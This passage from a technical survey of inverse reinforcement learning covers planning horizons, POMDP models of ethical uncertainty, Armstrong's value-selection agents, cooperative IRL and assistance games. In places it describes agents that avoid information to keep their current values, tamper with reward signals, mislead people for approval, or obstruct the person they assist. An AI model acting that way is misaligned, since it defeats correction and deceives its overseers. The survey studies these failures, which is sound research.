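To find such rewards, MacGlashan and Littman adapted maximum likelihood IRL, the 2011 method that adjusts reward weights to make the recorded actions more probable. They again replaced the maximum with an average weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities π, so that the values change smoothly with the weights. A tree search then computes each value and its gradient together:

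1. At a horizon of zero, set the value and the gradient to zero.
2. Otherwise, for every action and every state it might lead to, run the same procedure on that state with a horizon one step shorter.
3. Combine the results into the gradient of each Q-value: ∇Qʰ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [∇R(s, a, s′) + γ · ∇Vʰ⁻¹(s′)].
4. Average over the actions to get the gradient of the state's value: ∇Vʰ(s) = Σ [πʰ(a | s) · ∇Qʰ(s, a) + Qʰ(s, a) · ∇πʰ(a | s)].

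The final term is needed because changing the weights also changes which actions the agent prefers. The search always stops after h levels, so unlike the 2011 calculation, it doesn't need to converge. The amount of computation depends on the horizon and the number of branches, not on the size of the problem. With five actions and deterministic outcomes, a horizon of five gives 3,125 sequences of actions. The program can store and reuse results for states it reaches more than once, and it can sample a few outcomes when an action has many.

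### From imitation to ordinary IRL

MacGlashan and Littman treated a horizon of zero as a special case, in which the reward scores each action directly in each state. Otherwise, all actions would be equally good and the agent would act at random. They gave each action its own copy of the state features, with its own weights. Applying the Boltzmann formula to these scores gives logistic regression, a standard classifier. This method does not use the model of the environment, so it is imitation learning.

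With a horizon long enough to cover the whole task, the method becomes ordinary IRL, and the best reward function may be the demonstrator's own. At intermediate horizons, the learned reward has to account for consequences beyond the planning horizon. MacGlashan and Littman expected the learned reward to resemble the demonstrator's Q-values at a horizon of zero and the state values at a horizon of one.

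This happens because the method assigns zero value to everything beyond the horizon. RHIP, the route-prediction method in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, also has a limited horizon, but it adds the value of the best path from the horizon to the destination. A distant goal can then influence the first step without relying on rewards along the way.

*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) presents a different algorithm for continuous control problems with noisy demonstrations, under the same name as the 2015 method. It moves along the task, compares short stretches of simulated movement with the matching stretches of the demonstrations, and adjusts one cost function throughout. Xu, Gao and Hsu described the 2015 method as limited to discrete tasks, although two of the three experiments in which the 2015 method was tested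 had continuous states.

### Three small experiments

MacGlashan and Littman deliberately used very few demonstrations and tested the learner in situations the demonstrations had not covered. They compared learners with several planning horizons against a decision tree or logistic regression.

In the navigation task, an agent crossed a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The reward was 1 for reaching a blue cell, −10 for entering a red, green or purple cell, and 0 for any other cell. The learner saw four optimal routes. Two tests began at new starting points, and the third used a starting point the learner had seen but moved the goal. The table gives the number of obstacles the agent hit.

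| Method | New start 1 | New start 2 | New goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 4 | failed | 0.27 s |
| h = 0 | failed | failed | failed | 0.40 s |
| h = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| h = 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| h = 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

Learners with any lookahead reached the goal every time. But the penalty for an obstacle is ten times the reward for the goal, so under the demonstrator's rewards, all six trips with horizons of 1 and 6 were worse than never going to the goal. The learners on those trips had inferred the destination, but not the right balance between reaching it and avoiding obstacles.

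The learners differed in their reward features as well as their horizons. At h = 45, the learned reward could depend only on the type of cell, as the true reward did. The learners with shorter horizons also had features for the distance to the nearest cell of each type, which made it easy to learn a reward that rises towards the goal.

The second task was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One of the two researchers gave one demonstration in each of two conditions. The good demonstration started partway up the front slope, rolled back up the other side and then drove out, so it included the rocking. The bad demonstration started at the top of the back slope and only drove forward. The test always started at the bottom of the valley. The table gives the number of steps the car took to get out.

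| Method | After the good demonstration | After the bad demonstration | Training time (good / bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 115 | failed | 0.32 s / 0.23 s |
| h = 0 | 107 | failed | 0.47 s / 0.32 s |
| h = 1 | 134 | 147 | 0.86 s / 0.74 s |
| h = 4 | 139 | 141 | 6.80 s / 4.01 s |

With the good demonstration, imitation did best. MacGlashan and Littman suggested that the demonstrator had backed up further than necessary and that the learners with lookahead reproduced the mistake.

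The success after the bad demonstration is more surprising, since the learner never saw any rocking. The demonstrator had been slowest at the top of the back slope, so the learned reward was high for being there at low speed. This reward made the car back up from the bottom of the valley. It then drove forward, ran out of speed, backed up again and got out on the next attempt. The learner succeeded because of where the demonstrator happened to start, which had nothing to do with what the demonstrator wanted.

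The third task was a lunar lander game with five actions: strong thrust, weak thrust, coasting and turning either way. The learner saw two demonstrations, one starting near the landing pad and one further away. The easy test started between those two points and the hard one much further out. The table gives the number of steps to land on the pad.

| Method | Easy start | Hard start | Training time |
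|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34 | failed | 0.38 s |
| h = 0 | failed | failed | 1.41 s |
| h = 1 | 184 | 242 | 1.67 s |
| h = 3 | 188 | 115 | 4.15 s |
| h = 5 | 57 | 72 | 29.50 s |

Logistic regression performed best from the easy start by copying one of the demonstrations almost exactly, which didn't help from the hard start. At h = 5 the lander took off and headed quickly for the pad, while at shorter horizons it steadied itself in the air for a long time. The extra two steps of lookahead made training take seven times as long.

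The failure at h = 0 is weak evidence about imitation in general, because the reward features left out the lander's speed and angle, which a pilot needs to choose an action. The features described only the lander's position and whether it had touched down. Logistic regression did receive the speed and angle. With a horizon of one or more, the model of the environment supplies this information by predicting where each action will take the lander.

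The three experiments used eight demonstrations in total and tested each method seven times, with one result reported per test. They show that a little lookahead can help a learner succeed where imitation fails, but seven tests are too few to show how often it will. The method also needs an accurate model of how the environment responds to actions. MacGlashan and Littman suggested that rewards for particular actions might compensate for errors in that model, but a reward that did so would be even weaker evidence of what the demonstrator wants.

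### Means and ends in one number

In the navigation task, MacGlashan and Littman plotted the reward learned at h = 6 beside the true reward and the true state values. The true reward changes abruptly from cell to cell, while the state values rise smoothly towards the goal. The learned reward looked more like the state values, so it mixed what the demonstrator wanted with information about how to get it.

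Such advice can become wrong when the grid changes. Suppose a wall again closes the top right square of the small grid, and the robot uses the one-step rewards of 7.29, 8.10 and so on. It goes up and then right to the top middle square, where it can go back for 7.29 or enter the mud for 6. It goes back, returns for 8.10, and keeps moving between those two squares forever. A robot with the true rewards and a long enough horizon would cross the mud and reach the goal.

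Looking further ahead can also do harm if the rewards stay the same. In the open grid, a robot at the top right square can enter the goal, which earns 10 and ends the trip. If it looks two steps ahead, stepping back and returning is worth 8.10 + 0.9 × 9, or 16.2, so it never enters the goal. The learned reward works only with the planning horizon used to learn it, so an engineer who later gave the robot a planner with a longer horizon would make its behaviour worse.

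*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this problem in general. In its example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for health, it should look for healthier ice cream. The assistant cannot work out which to do from a reward that simply scores vegetables highly.

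They also showed that a small mixture of means and ends in the learned reward can lead to the worst possible outcome. Suppose an agent starts in an ordinary state, and each attempt to leave has a 1% chance of success. Success leads to a stepping stone with reward −1, then to a goal with reward 100, and then back to the ordinary state. The best policy earns about 0.97 per step on average. Now suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone +5 because it leads to the goal. Under that reward, pursuing the goal earns about 1.03 per step on average, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 at every step.

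The example works only if the agent can stay at a stepping stone but cannot return to the goal often. Marklund and colleagues proved the result only for this small problem, but they pointed to a real case in a 2018 study of Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Agents with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

They studied learning from people's choices between short recordings of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people judge only what happens in the recording. If people also consider what will happen afterwards, and each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the method learns the state values and treats them as rewards. This is the same error as counting everything beyond a horizon as zero, but it comes from a wrong assumption about people rather than a wish to save computing time.

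One remedy is to learn the two parts separately. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the function f in their method from a reward g and a second function v (which they called h):

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ · v(s′) − v(s)

They proved that if the true reward depends only on the state and every action has a certain outcome, successful training recovers the true reward as g and the state values as v, each up to a constant. A designer can then keep g and discard v. The proof assumes that the demonstrator and the learner both plan over the whole task. With a short horizon, making the reward depend only on the state is not enough, since the navigation rewards learned at h = 6 had this form and still looked like state values.

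### Why a shorter horizon can predict better

Saving time is not the only reason to plan less far ahead. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner with few demonstrations can match the demonstrator better if it uses a shorter horizon than the demonstrator does. They varied the discount factor, since a low one also makes distant rewards unimportant. Write γ₀ for the demonstrator's discount factor and γ for the learner's. With probability 1 − δ, the value lost by following the learner's policy is at most

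2Rmax/(1−γ)² · √(log(|S| · |Π| / δ) / 2N) + Rmax · (γ₀−γ) / ((1−γ₀)(1−γ))

Here N is the number of recorded actions, |S| the number of states and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at the learner's discount factor γ. The first term is the error from too little data, which grows with γ. The second is the error from planning less far ahead than the demonstrator, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ₀. A γ between 0 and γ₀ can therefore give the lowest limit on the error.

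The limit is too loose to help choose γ. For 100 states, a true discount factor of 0.99 and 90% confidence, it guarantees a loss below half the maximum only with more than 550,000 recorded actions.

The explanation behind it is also open to doubt. Xu and colleagues argued that a short horizon prevents overfitting because it leaves fewer policies to choose from, and only one when γ is zero. But their proof assumes that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. If the learner can choose those rewards freely, as in MacGlashan and Littman's h = 0, it can reproduce any policy without looking ahead, so the shortest horizon is as flexible as any other.

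Their experiments support the finding better than the explanation. MacGlashan and Littman tested Ng and Russell's algorithm and maximum entropy IRL on four kinds of grid problem with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learner chose a different action from the demonstrator. A lower discount factor gave fewer errors in every task and with every amount of data. The best discount factor was high when data were very scarce, fell as data increased, and later rose again, whereas the formula predicts only a rise. With plenty of data, Ng and Russell's algorithm also made few errors at very low discount factors because it could match the demonstrator action by action, which would have been impossible with only one policy available.

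A designer can set aside a fifth of the data, try several discount factors and keep the one that best predicts the withheld actions. Xu and colleagues found that this came very close to the best possible choice. But the withheld actions come from the demonstrator's own environment, where a reward full of advice about how to act can predict them as well as the true reward.

### People whose foresight varies

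So far only the learner has had a short horizon, but people don't plan indefinitely either. A robot that looks only three steps ahead will walk through the mud whenever the mud penalty is below 9. A learner that sees this but assumes unlimited foresight would conclude that the penalty is below 1.71, mistaking the robot's failure to see the detour for not minding the mud. The learner can also overestimate the penalty. If the robot plans far ahead and takes the detour, a learner that assumes three steps of foresight will infer a penalty above 9, and a robot with that penalty would refuse to cross the mud even if a wall blocked the detour.

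The inferred rewards can therefore be right only if the horizon is right, and both are usually unknown. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) considered demonstrators who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Not knowing the discount factors enlarges the set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations, so they developed two algorithms that infer one shared reward function and a discount factor for each demonstrator.

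The same person may also look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, extended adversarial IRL to allow for this. Their model has one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps (its horizon). Each policy has its own estimate of what comes after its horizon, so the shared reward doesn't have to include it. After training these parts, they fitted a network that gives the probability of each horizon in each state.

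They applied the model to recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The horizons ranged from 2 to 10 steps for the pedestrians and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the drivers. The table gives the percentage of actions in withheld recordings that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9 | 62.9 |
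| One short horizon throughout | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Mix of horizons, fixed during each trip | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Mix of horizons, varying with the situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Direct imitation | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Among the models that learn a reward, the one with varying foresight did best on both tasks. But direct imitation predicted people's actions more accurately, so the case for the model depends on whether the rewards and planning horizons it infers are informative in themselves.

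The evidence on the rewards is mixed. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so Kim and colleagues compared the learned reward with the one from standard adversarial IRL. The correlation was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, only slightly lower than between two training runs of the new model. Allowing for limited foresight therefore improved the predictions without changing the inferred reward much. The reward can also depend on the action. Fu and colleagues had shown that such a function, if trained perfectly without the separate v, measures how good each action is compared with the best one, which would again mix means with ends. In practice the learned reward differed from behaviour, because it favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten kinds of traffic situation that Kim and colleagues examined, while participants waited more often in six of them.

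The evidence on the horizons is weaker. Pedestrians whose inferred horizon varied less tended to report more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30, but this was no longer statistically significant after allowing for how well they did the task. Drivers who scored higher on a measure of acting without thinking lengthened their horizon more when they came close to the car ahead. That correlation was 0.42 after allowing for task scores, but the change in horizon did not reproduce well between training runs. Kim and colleagues suggested a more direct test in which the same people are put under time pressure to see whether their inferred horizon gets shorter.

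## An agent uncertain about what is ethical: Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016

Most of the learners described so far first infer a reward function from demonstrations and then act on it. A machine that should behave ethically may have to act before it has finished learning, and some of its actions, such as asking a question, can teach it more. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) combined learning and acting in one decision problem. They assumed a single true ethical utility function, which the agent should maximise but cannot observe, so it has to infer what is ethical from indirect evidence while it acts.

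### Decisions with a hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends an MDP to cases where the agent may not know which state it is in. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(ω | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing ω after action a leads to state s′. The robot in the grid, for example, might see which square it is on without knowing the mud penalty.

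The agent keeps a belief b, which gives each possible state a probability, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(ω | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum is over the states the agent may have been in before. Since the agent cannot see the state, its policy chooses an action from the history of observations. The expected value of a policy is its value in each possible starting state, weighted by the belief:

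V(π, b) = Σ b(s) · V(π, s)

An action can be worth taking even if it earns nothing, because the resulting observation may improve later choices.

Abel and colleagues made the ethical utility function part of the hidden state, next to ordinary unknowns such as whether a room is on fire. If the utility function u is the only unknown, the update becomes

b′(u) ∝ P(ω | u, a) · b(u)

To learn from a person's behaviour, the agent needs the probability of that behaviour under each candidate u, which the four IRL methods of 2007 to 2015 supply. Abel and colleagues also suggested learning from people's feedback and from instructions in ordinary language. In their experiments, however, the agent learns only by asking a question, and the answer is always right.

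Abel, MacGlashan and Littman contrasted their POMDP with systems that reason from ethical rules. MedEthEx, a 2006 program for medical dilemmas, learns from examples which duty should override another, but its designers must supply the duties. The POMDP needs no rules, but its designer must supply a set of candidate utility functions with a prior, and a model of how people's behaviour depends on them. The agent cannot learn the true utility function if it is not among the candidates.

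### Armstrong's agent and the wish not to know

The proposal was partly a response to Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. Armstrong's agent also considers several utility functions, but it maximises a weighted mixture of them, which Abel and colleagues call a meta-utility function, and the weights change as it learns. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

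Σ P(w | e, a) · Σ u(w) · P(C(u) | w)

The first sum is over possible worlds w, given the evidence e and the action. The second is over utility functions u, where C(u) means that u is the correct utility function.

Armstrong used a problem called Cake or Death, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, to show what can go wrong. An agent can bake one cake or kill three people, and it thinks the two are equally likely to be ethical. The cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical and 0 otherwise, and the deaths are worth 3 in total if killing is ethical and 0 otherwise. The agent can also ask which is ethical before it acts.

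In a common simplification of the formula, the weights depend on the evidence and the action, but not on the world. The agent then judges its future actions by its present values, which give equal weight to cake and death. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake, which is worth 0.5 by those values. If it hears "death", it will kill, which is worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, while killing without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask.

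The full formula avoids this mistake, because under it the cake is worth 1 in any world where the agent has learned that baking is ethical. But suppose the agent works out beforehand that the answer will be "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1. If the agent does not ask, its weights stay at one half each and killing is worth 1.5, so it again avoids asking.

To exclude such cases, Armstrong proposed a rule called conservation of expected ethics. Under this rule, no action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give to any utility function. An agent certain to hear "cake" would then already have to be certain that baking is ethical.

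Armstrong found that this rule must also hold conditionally on any fact. Suppose the agent can do one of the two things three times (the easy option) and the other only once (the hard option), and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects a value of 1.5, because it will choose the easy option and be right half the time. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the hard option is the ethical one. It would then choose the hard option, for a value of 1, so it would prefer not to hear the news. On average, the news makes neither cake nor death more likely to be ethical, so only the conditional version of the rule forbids this behaviour.

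Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that obeys the rule, and instead described one that is indifferent to changes in its values. It maximises a utility function u until a signal tells it to switch to another function v, and from then on it maximises

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

The two added constants cancel whatever the agent would gain or lose by switching, so it has no reason to resist or cause the signal. Abel and colleagues objected that the agent then has no reason to learn what is ethical either. Armstrong noted that it would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

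### Why the POMDP agent gains nothing by avoiding information

In the POMDP, the agent's objective never changes. Its reward depends on whether baking is ethical, which is a fixed fact, whatever the agent believes. If the agent is sure that a reliable person will answer "cake", it must already be sure that baking is ethical, and killing is worth nothing to it whether it asks or not. Armstrong's rule follows from Bayes' rule here, because the probability the agent expects to assign to a fixed fact after seeing evidence equals the probability it assigns now.

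Free information can never lower the agent's expected reward, because the agent could always ignore it:

Σ P(ω) · max E[reward | a, ω] ≥ max E[reward | a]

On the left the agent chooses its action after observing ω, and on the right it chooses without observing anything. Abel and colleagues compared three policies for Cake or Death:

| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected value |
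|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The best policy is to ask, but asking raises the agent's expected reward by only 0.5, from 1.5 to 2. If asking also reduced its reward by more than that, the agent would kill three people while thinking it 50% likely that killing is wrong, because the example has no penalty for killing wrongly. With such a penalty above 2, baking at once would be better than killing at once.

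Abel and colleagues pointed out that the agent avoids gathering information when doing so would cause too much harm. For example, they wrote that it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. This is true only if the agent already assigns enough probability to utility functions under which the experiments are very bad.

The argument for asking also depends on an accurate observation function. If the agent models every answer as correct and one person is mistaken, the agent becomes certain of the wrong utility function. No later evidence can correct this error, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

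They also answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection that an intelligent reinforcement learner would tamper with its own reward signal. They replied that this applies to an agent whose goal is to receive reward signals. An agent that knows how reward depends on the state of the world plans to change the world, and a false signal would not help it do so.

### Watching instead of asking

A machine that learns from demonstrations would watch people rather than ask. Suppose the agent sees someone with the same two options choose to bake, and assumes that this person is Boltzmann-rational and acts on the true ethical utility function. Baking and killing then have Q-values of 1 and 0 if baking is ethical, and 0 and 3 if killing is. The conclusion depends on β:

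| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the person bakes if baking is ethical | 73% | 52% |
| Probability that the person bakes if killing is ethical | 5% | 43% |
| Agent's new belief that baking is ethical | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Expected value of baking | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Expected value of killing | 0.18 | 1.34 |

The agent bakes at β = 1 but still kills at β = 0.1, because it then treats the person's choice as mostly chance. It bakes only if it is more than 75% sure that baking is ethical, and at β = 0.1 it must see six people in a row choose to bake to become that sure.

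The same calculation gives the expected value of watching one person before acting. At β = 1 it is 1.79, a little less than the 2 for asking. At β = 0.1 it is 1.5, the same as killing at once, because the agent will kill no matter what it sees the person do. Watching therefore gains the agent nothing, though a reliable answer still would. Behaviour alone does not reveal β, so the designer's guess about how careless people are can determine whether the agent bakes or kills.

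### Burning Room

In Abel and colleagues' second example, a person tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route takes the robot through it, and the fire destroys the robot with probability 70%. The long route avoids the fire, but the fire destroys the object with probability 5% before the robot gets there. The robot receives a reward of 10 for fetching the object by the short route, 6 for fetching it by the long route, and −10 if the object is destroyed. The reward for losing the robot is −20 if the person values the robot more than the object, and −5 if the person values the object more. The robot does not know which the person values more, and it can ask for a reward of −0.5.

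If there is no fire, the robot should take the short route without asking. Abel and colleagues concluded that if there is a fire, it should ask, then take the short route if the person prefers the object and the long route if the person prefers the robot.

Their own figures support this only for some beliefs. They value the long route at 5.7, and the short route at 6.5 if the person prefers the object and −11 if the person prefers the robot. With even odds and no discounting, asking is worth

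−0.5 + ½ · 5.7 + ½ · 6.5 = 5.6

This is slightly less than the 5.7 for taking the long route immediately. Asking is the best policy only if the probability that the person prefers the object is between 62.5% and 97%.

The figures also contain errors. The 5.7 is 95% of 6 and leaves out the 5% chance of losing 10. Including that loss lowers the value to 5.2. The two figures for the short route make different assumptions about what happens when the robot burns. The 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which assumes the person still gets the object. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which assumes the person does not get it but includes no penalty for losing it. The table compares the published figures with two consistent versions, one in which the object always gets out and one in which it burns with the robot.

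| Version | Short route, person prefers robot | Short route, person prefers object | Long route | Ask first, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −11 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Object always gets out | −4 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 5.35 |
| Object burns with the robot | −18 | −7.5 | 5.2 | 4.7 |

If the object always gets out, asking is best when the probability that the person prefers the object is between 38% and 95%. At even odds the advantage is small, and a discount factor below about 0.97 reverses it, because asking delays everything else by a step. If the object burns with the robot, the long route is better whatever the person prefers, so there is no reason to ask. Whether the robot should ask therefore depends on whether the object would burn with it, which has nothing to do with ethics.

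### Open problems

Abel and colleagues listed five open problems, the first of which is computation. No algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP that runs for an unlimited number of steps. If the number of steps is limited, the best policy can be computed, but this usually takes too long. They called for approximate methods with a guaranteed limit on the error, so that an agent never strays far from the best ethical behaviour.

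Their second problem is that other people may act unethically or have conflicting aims, and the agent may need game theory to deal with them. The third is who should teach the agent. One person could be responsible for both its lessons and its actions, or the agent could learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them. The designer has to choose the combination, which is itself a moral question that the POMDP does not settle.

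The fourth problem is how an agent can explain its beliefs and plans to the people around it. The last is how to define the "singularity", a hypothetical explosion of machine intelligence, precisely enough to show what assumptions it depends on.

Few researchers in machine ethics took up the POMDP. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work published before January 2024. They listed two papers that used POMDPs, seven that used IRL or a variant of it, and thirteen that gave an agent several objectives, usually including ethics. Researchers developed the idea of a hidden reward further in work on robots and assistants that help a particular person.

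### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Abel and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, a source of answers and demonstrations. Later in 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player. In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

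R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H and a_R are their actions and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over it and watches what the human does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave two reasons why a robot should not simply run IRL and adopt the reward it infers. First, a robot that learned this way that a person wants coffee in the morning would want coffee for itself, when it should fetch coffee for the person. Sharing the human's reward solves this, because the robot earns reward when the human gets the coffee. Second, IRL assumes that the demonstrator does the task as well as possible without considering the learner. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to show it where the spare supplies are and what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate.

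"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proves that teaching can be better than expert behaviour, using an example about office supplies. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would conclude that the human clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore reduces the value of the human's items by 0.02 but increases the value of the robot's by 4.1.

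In the best pair of strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, 2 + 90 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), have the same value as 1 + 50 of each, worth 51. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

In simulations on a grid, the robot learned by maximum entropy IRL from either expert or teaching demonstrations. The expert went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, while the teacher also visited a second good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the human's behaviour was moderately noisy. The robot learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, too many reward functions predicted the same path for it to tell them apart.

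The teacher in these simulations knew exactly how the robot would learn, which people usually don't. The result still matters for the Bayesian and maximum entropy methods. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described these methods as ways for a robot to respond to a human who acts noisily and alone, but a person who knows that a robot is learning has a reason to behave differently.

### Actions as deliberate signals

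A robot that ignores this possibility can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) showed this with a task in which a person and a robot take turns adding the last two blocks to a structure. One target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot thinks this only 20% likely. A block at the side fits either shape. Someone who wanted the other shape would place it there half the time, while someone who wanted this shape always would, so the robot's belief rises to

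0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 · ½) = 33%

The robot still thinks the other shape is more probable, so it puts its block on top. If the person puts the first block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side. Either way, they build the wrong shape. This happens whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal, even if it assumes the person is perfectly rational.

Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves to inform it. Someone who wanted one block on top would put it there first, because that leaves the robot in no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean that the person wants both there. The robot now builds the right shape whatever its initial belief.

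They proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy if every goal has its own distinguishing moves and those moves don't reduce the person's reward. The proof assumes ideally rational players. A person who wants the other shape but happens to start at the side would mislead a robot that reasons this way. They tested the method only by calculation on the block example.

### From small games to Minecraft

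CIRL games also belong to a wider class called assistance games, in which an assistant helps someone whose goal it does not fully know. The main obstacle to using them has been computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single-agent POMDP can represent a CIRL game and that the robot needs to remember only its belief about θ, but the POMDP has an enormous number of possible actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human knows θ. Its method also allows for a human who is not fully rational.

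In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave efficient algorithms for a human and an assistant who play many rounds together. Over time, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The human's preferences may change between rounds, but the guarantee requires the human, as well as the assistant, to follow a particular learning algorithm.

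In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a game far too large to solve exactly. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier studies. Each correct change to a block earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1.

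PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed on this task. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Training it only on points from its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

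Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. One neural network produces four outputs:

- the assistant's next action
- the value of the current situation
- the probable type of block at each position in the finished house
- the person's next action

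The last two let the search estimate rewards and responses that the assistant cannot know in advance. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the best version of PPO built 7%.

The assistant also needs an accurate model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models with the recordings. The model closest to Boltzmann rationality, trained to maximise reward with some randomness, predicted people's actions worst, with an average error of 12.2 on a logarithmic scale, against 1.9 for a model that imitated the recordings. But the imitating model built too slowly, finishing 41% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. A model that combined imitation with planning had an error of 2.0 and finished 75%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant.

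They compared this assistant with two others. One predicted what the person would do next and did it when confident, much like code-completion software. The other started from the same predictor and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table gives the results with the simulated person.

| Assistant | Actions needed from the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
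| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study, human participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others. But the participants had the finished plan in front of them, so they always knew exactly what they wanted.

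### Questions for a language model to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training chatbots in the same way. The usual method rewards answers that people approve of, so a chatbot can earn reward by misleading them. In an assistance game, reward depends on whether the person's task gets done, so the chatbot has a reason to ask when the task is unclear.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied this idea to existing language models without further training. In their method, REVOIR, the model keeps a short list of guesses about what the user wants, weighted by how well each fits the conversation. It simulates the answers the user might give to a question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the penalty for asking, the same comparison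 the robot makes in Burning Room.

They tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. After learning from a few example users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

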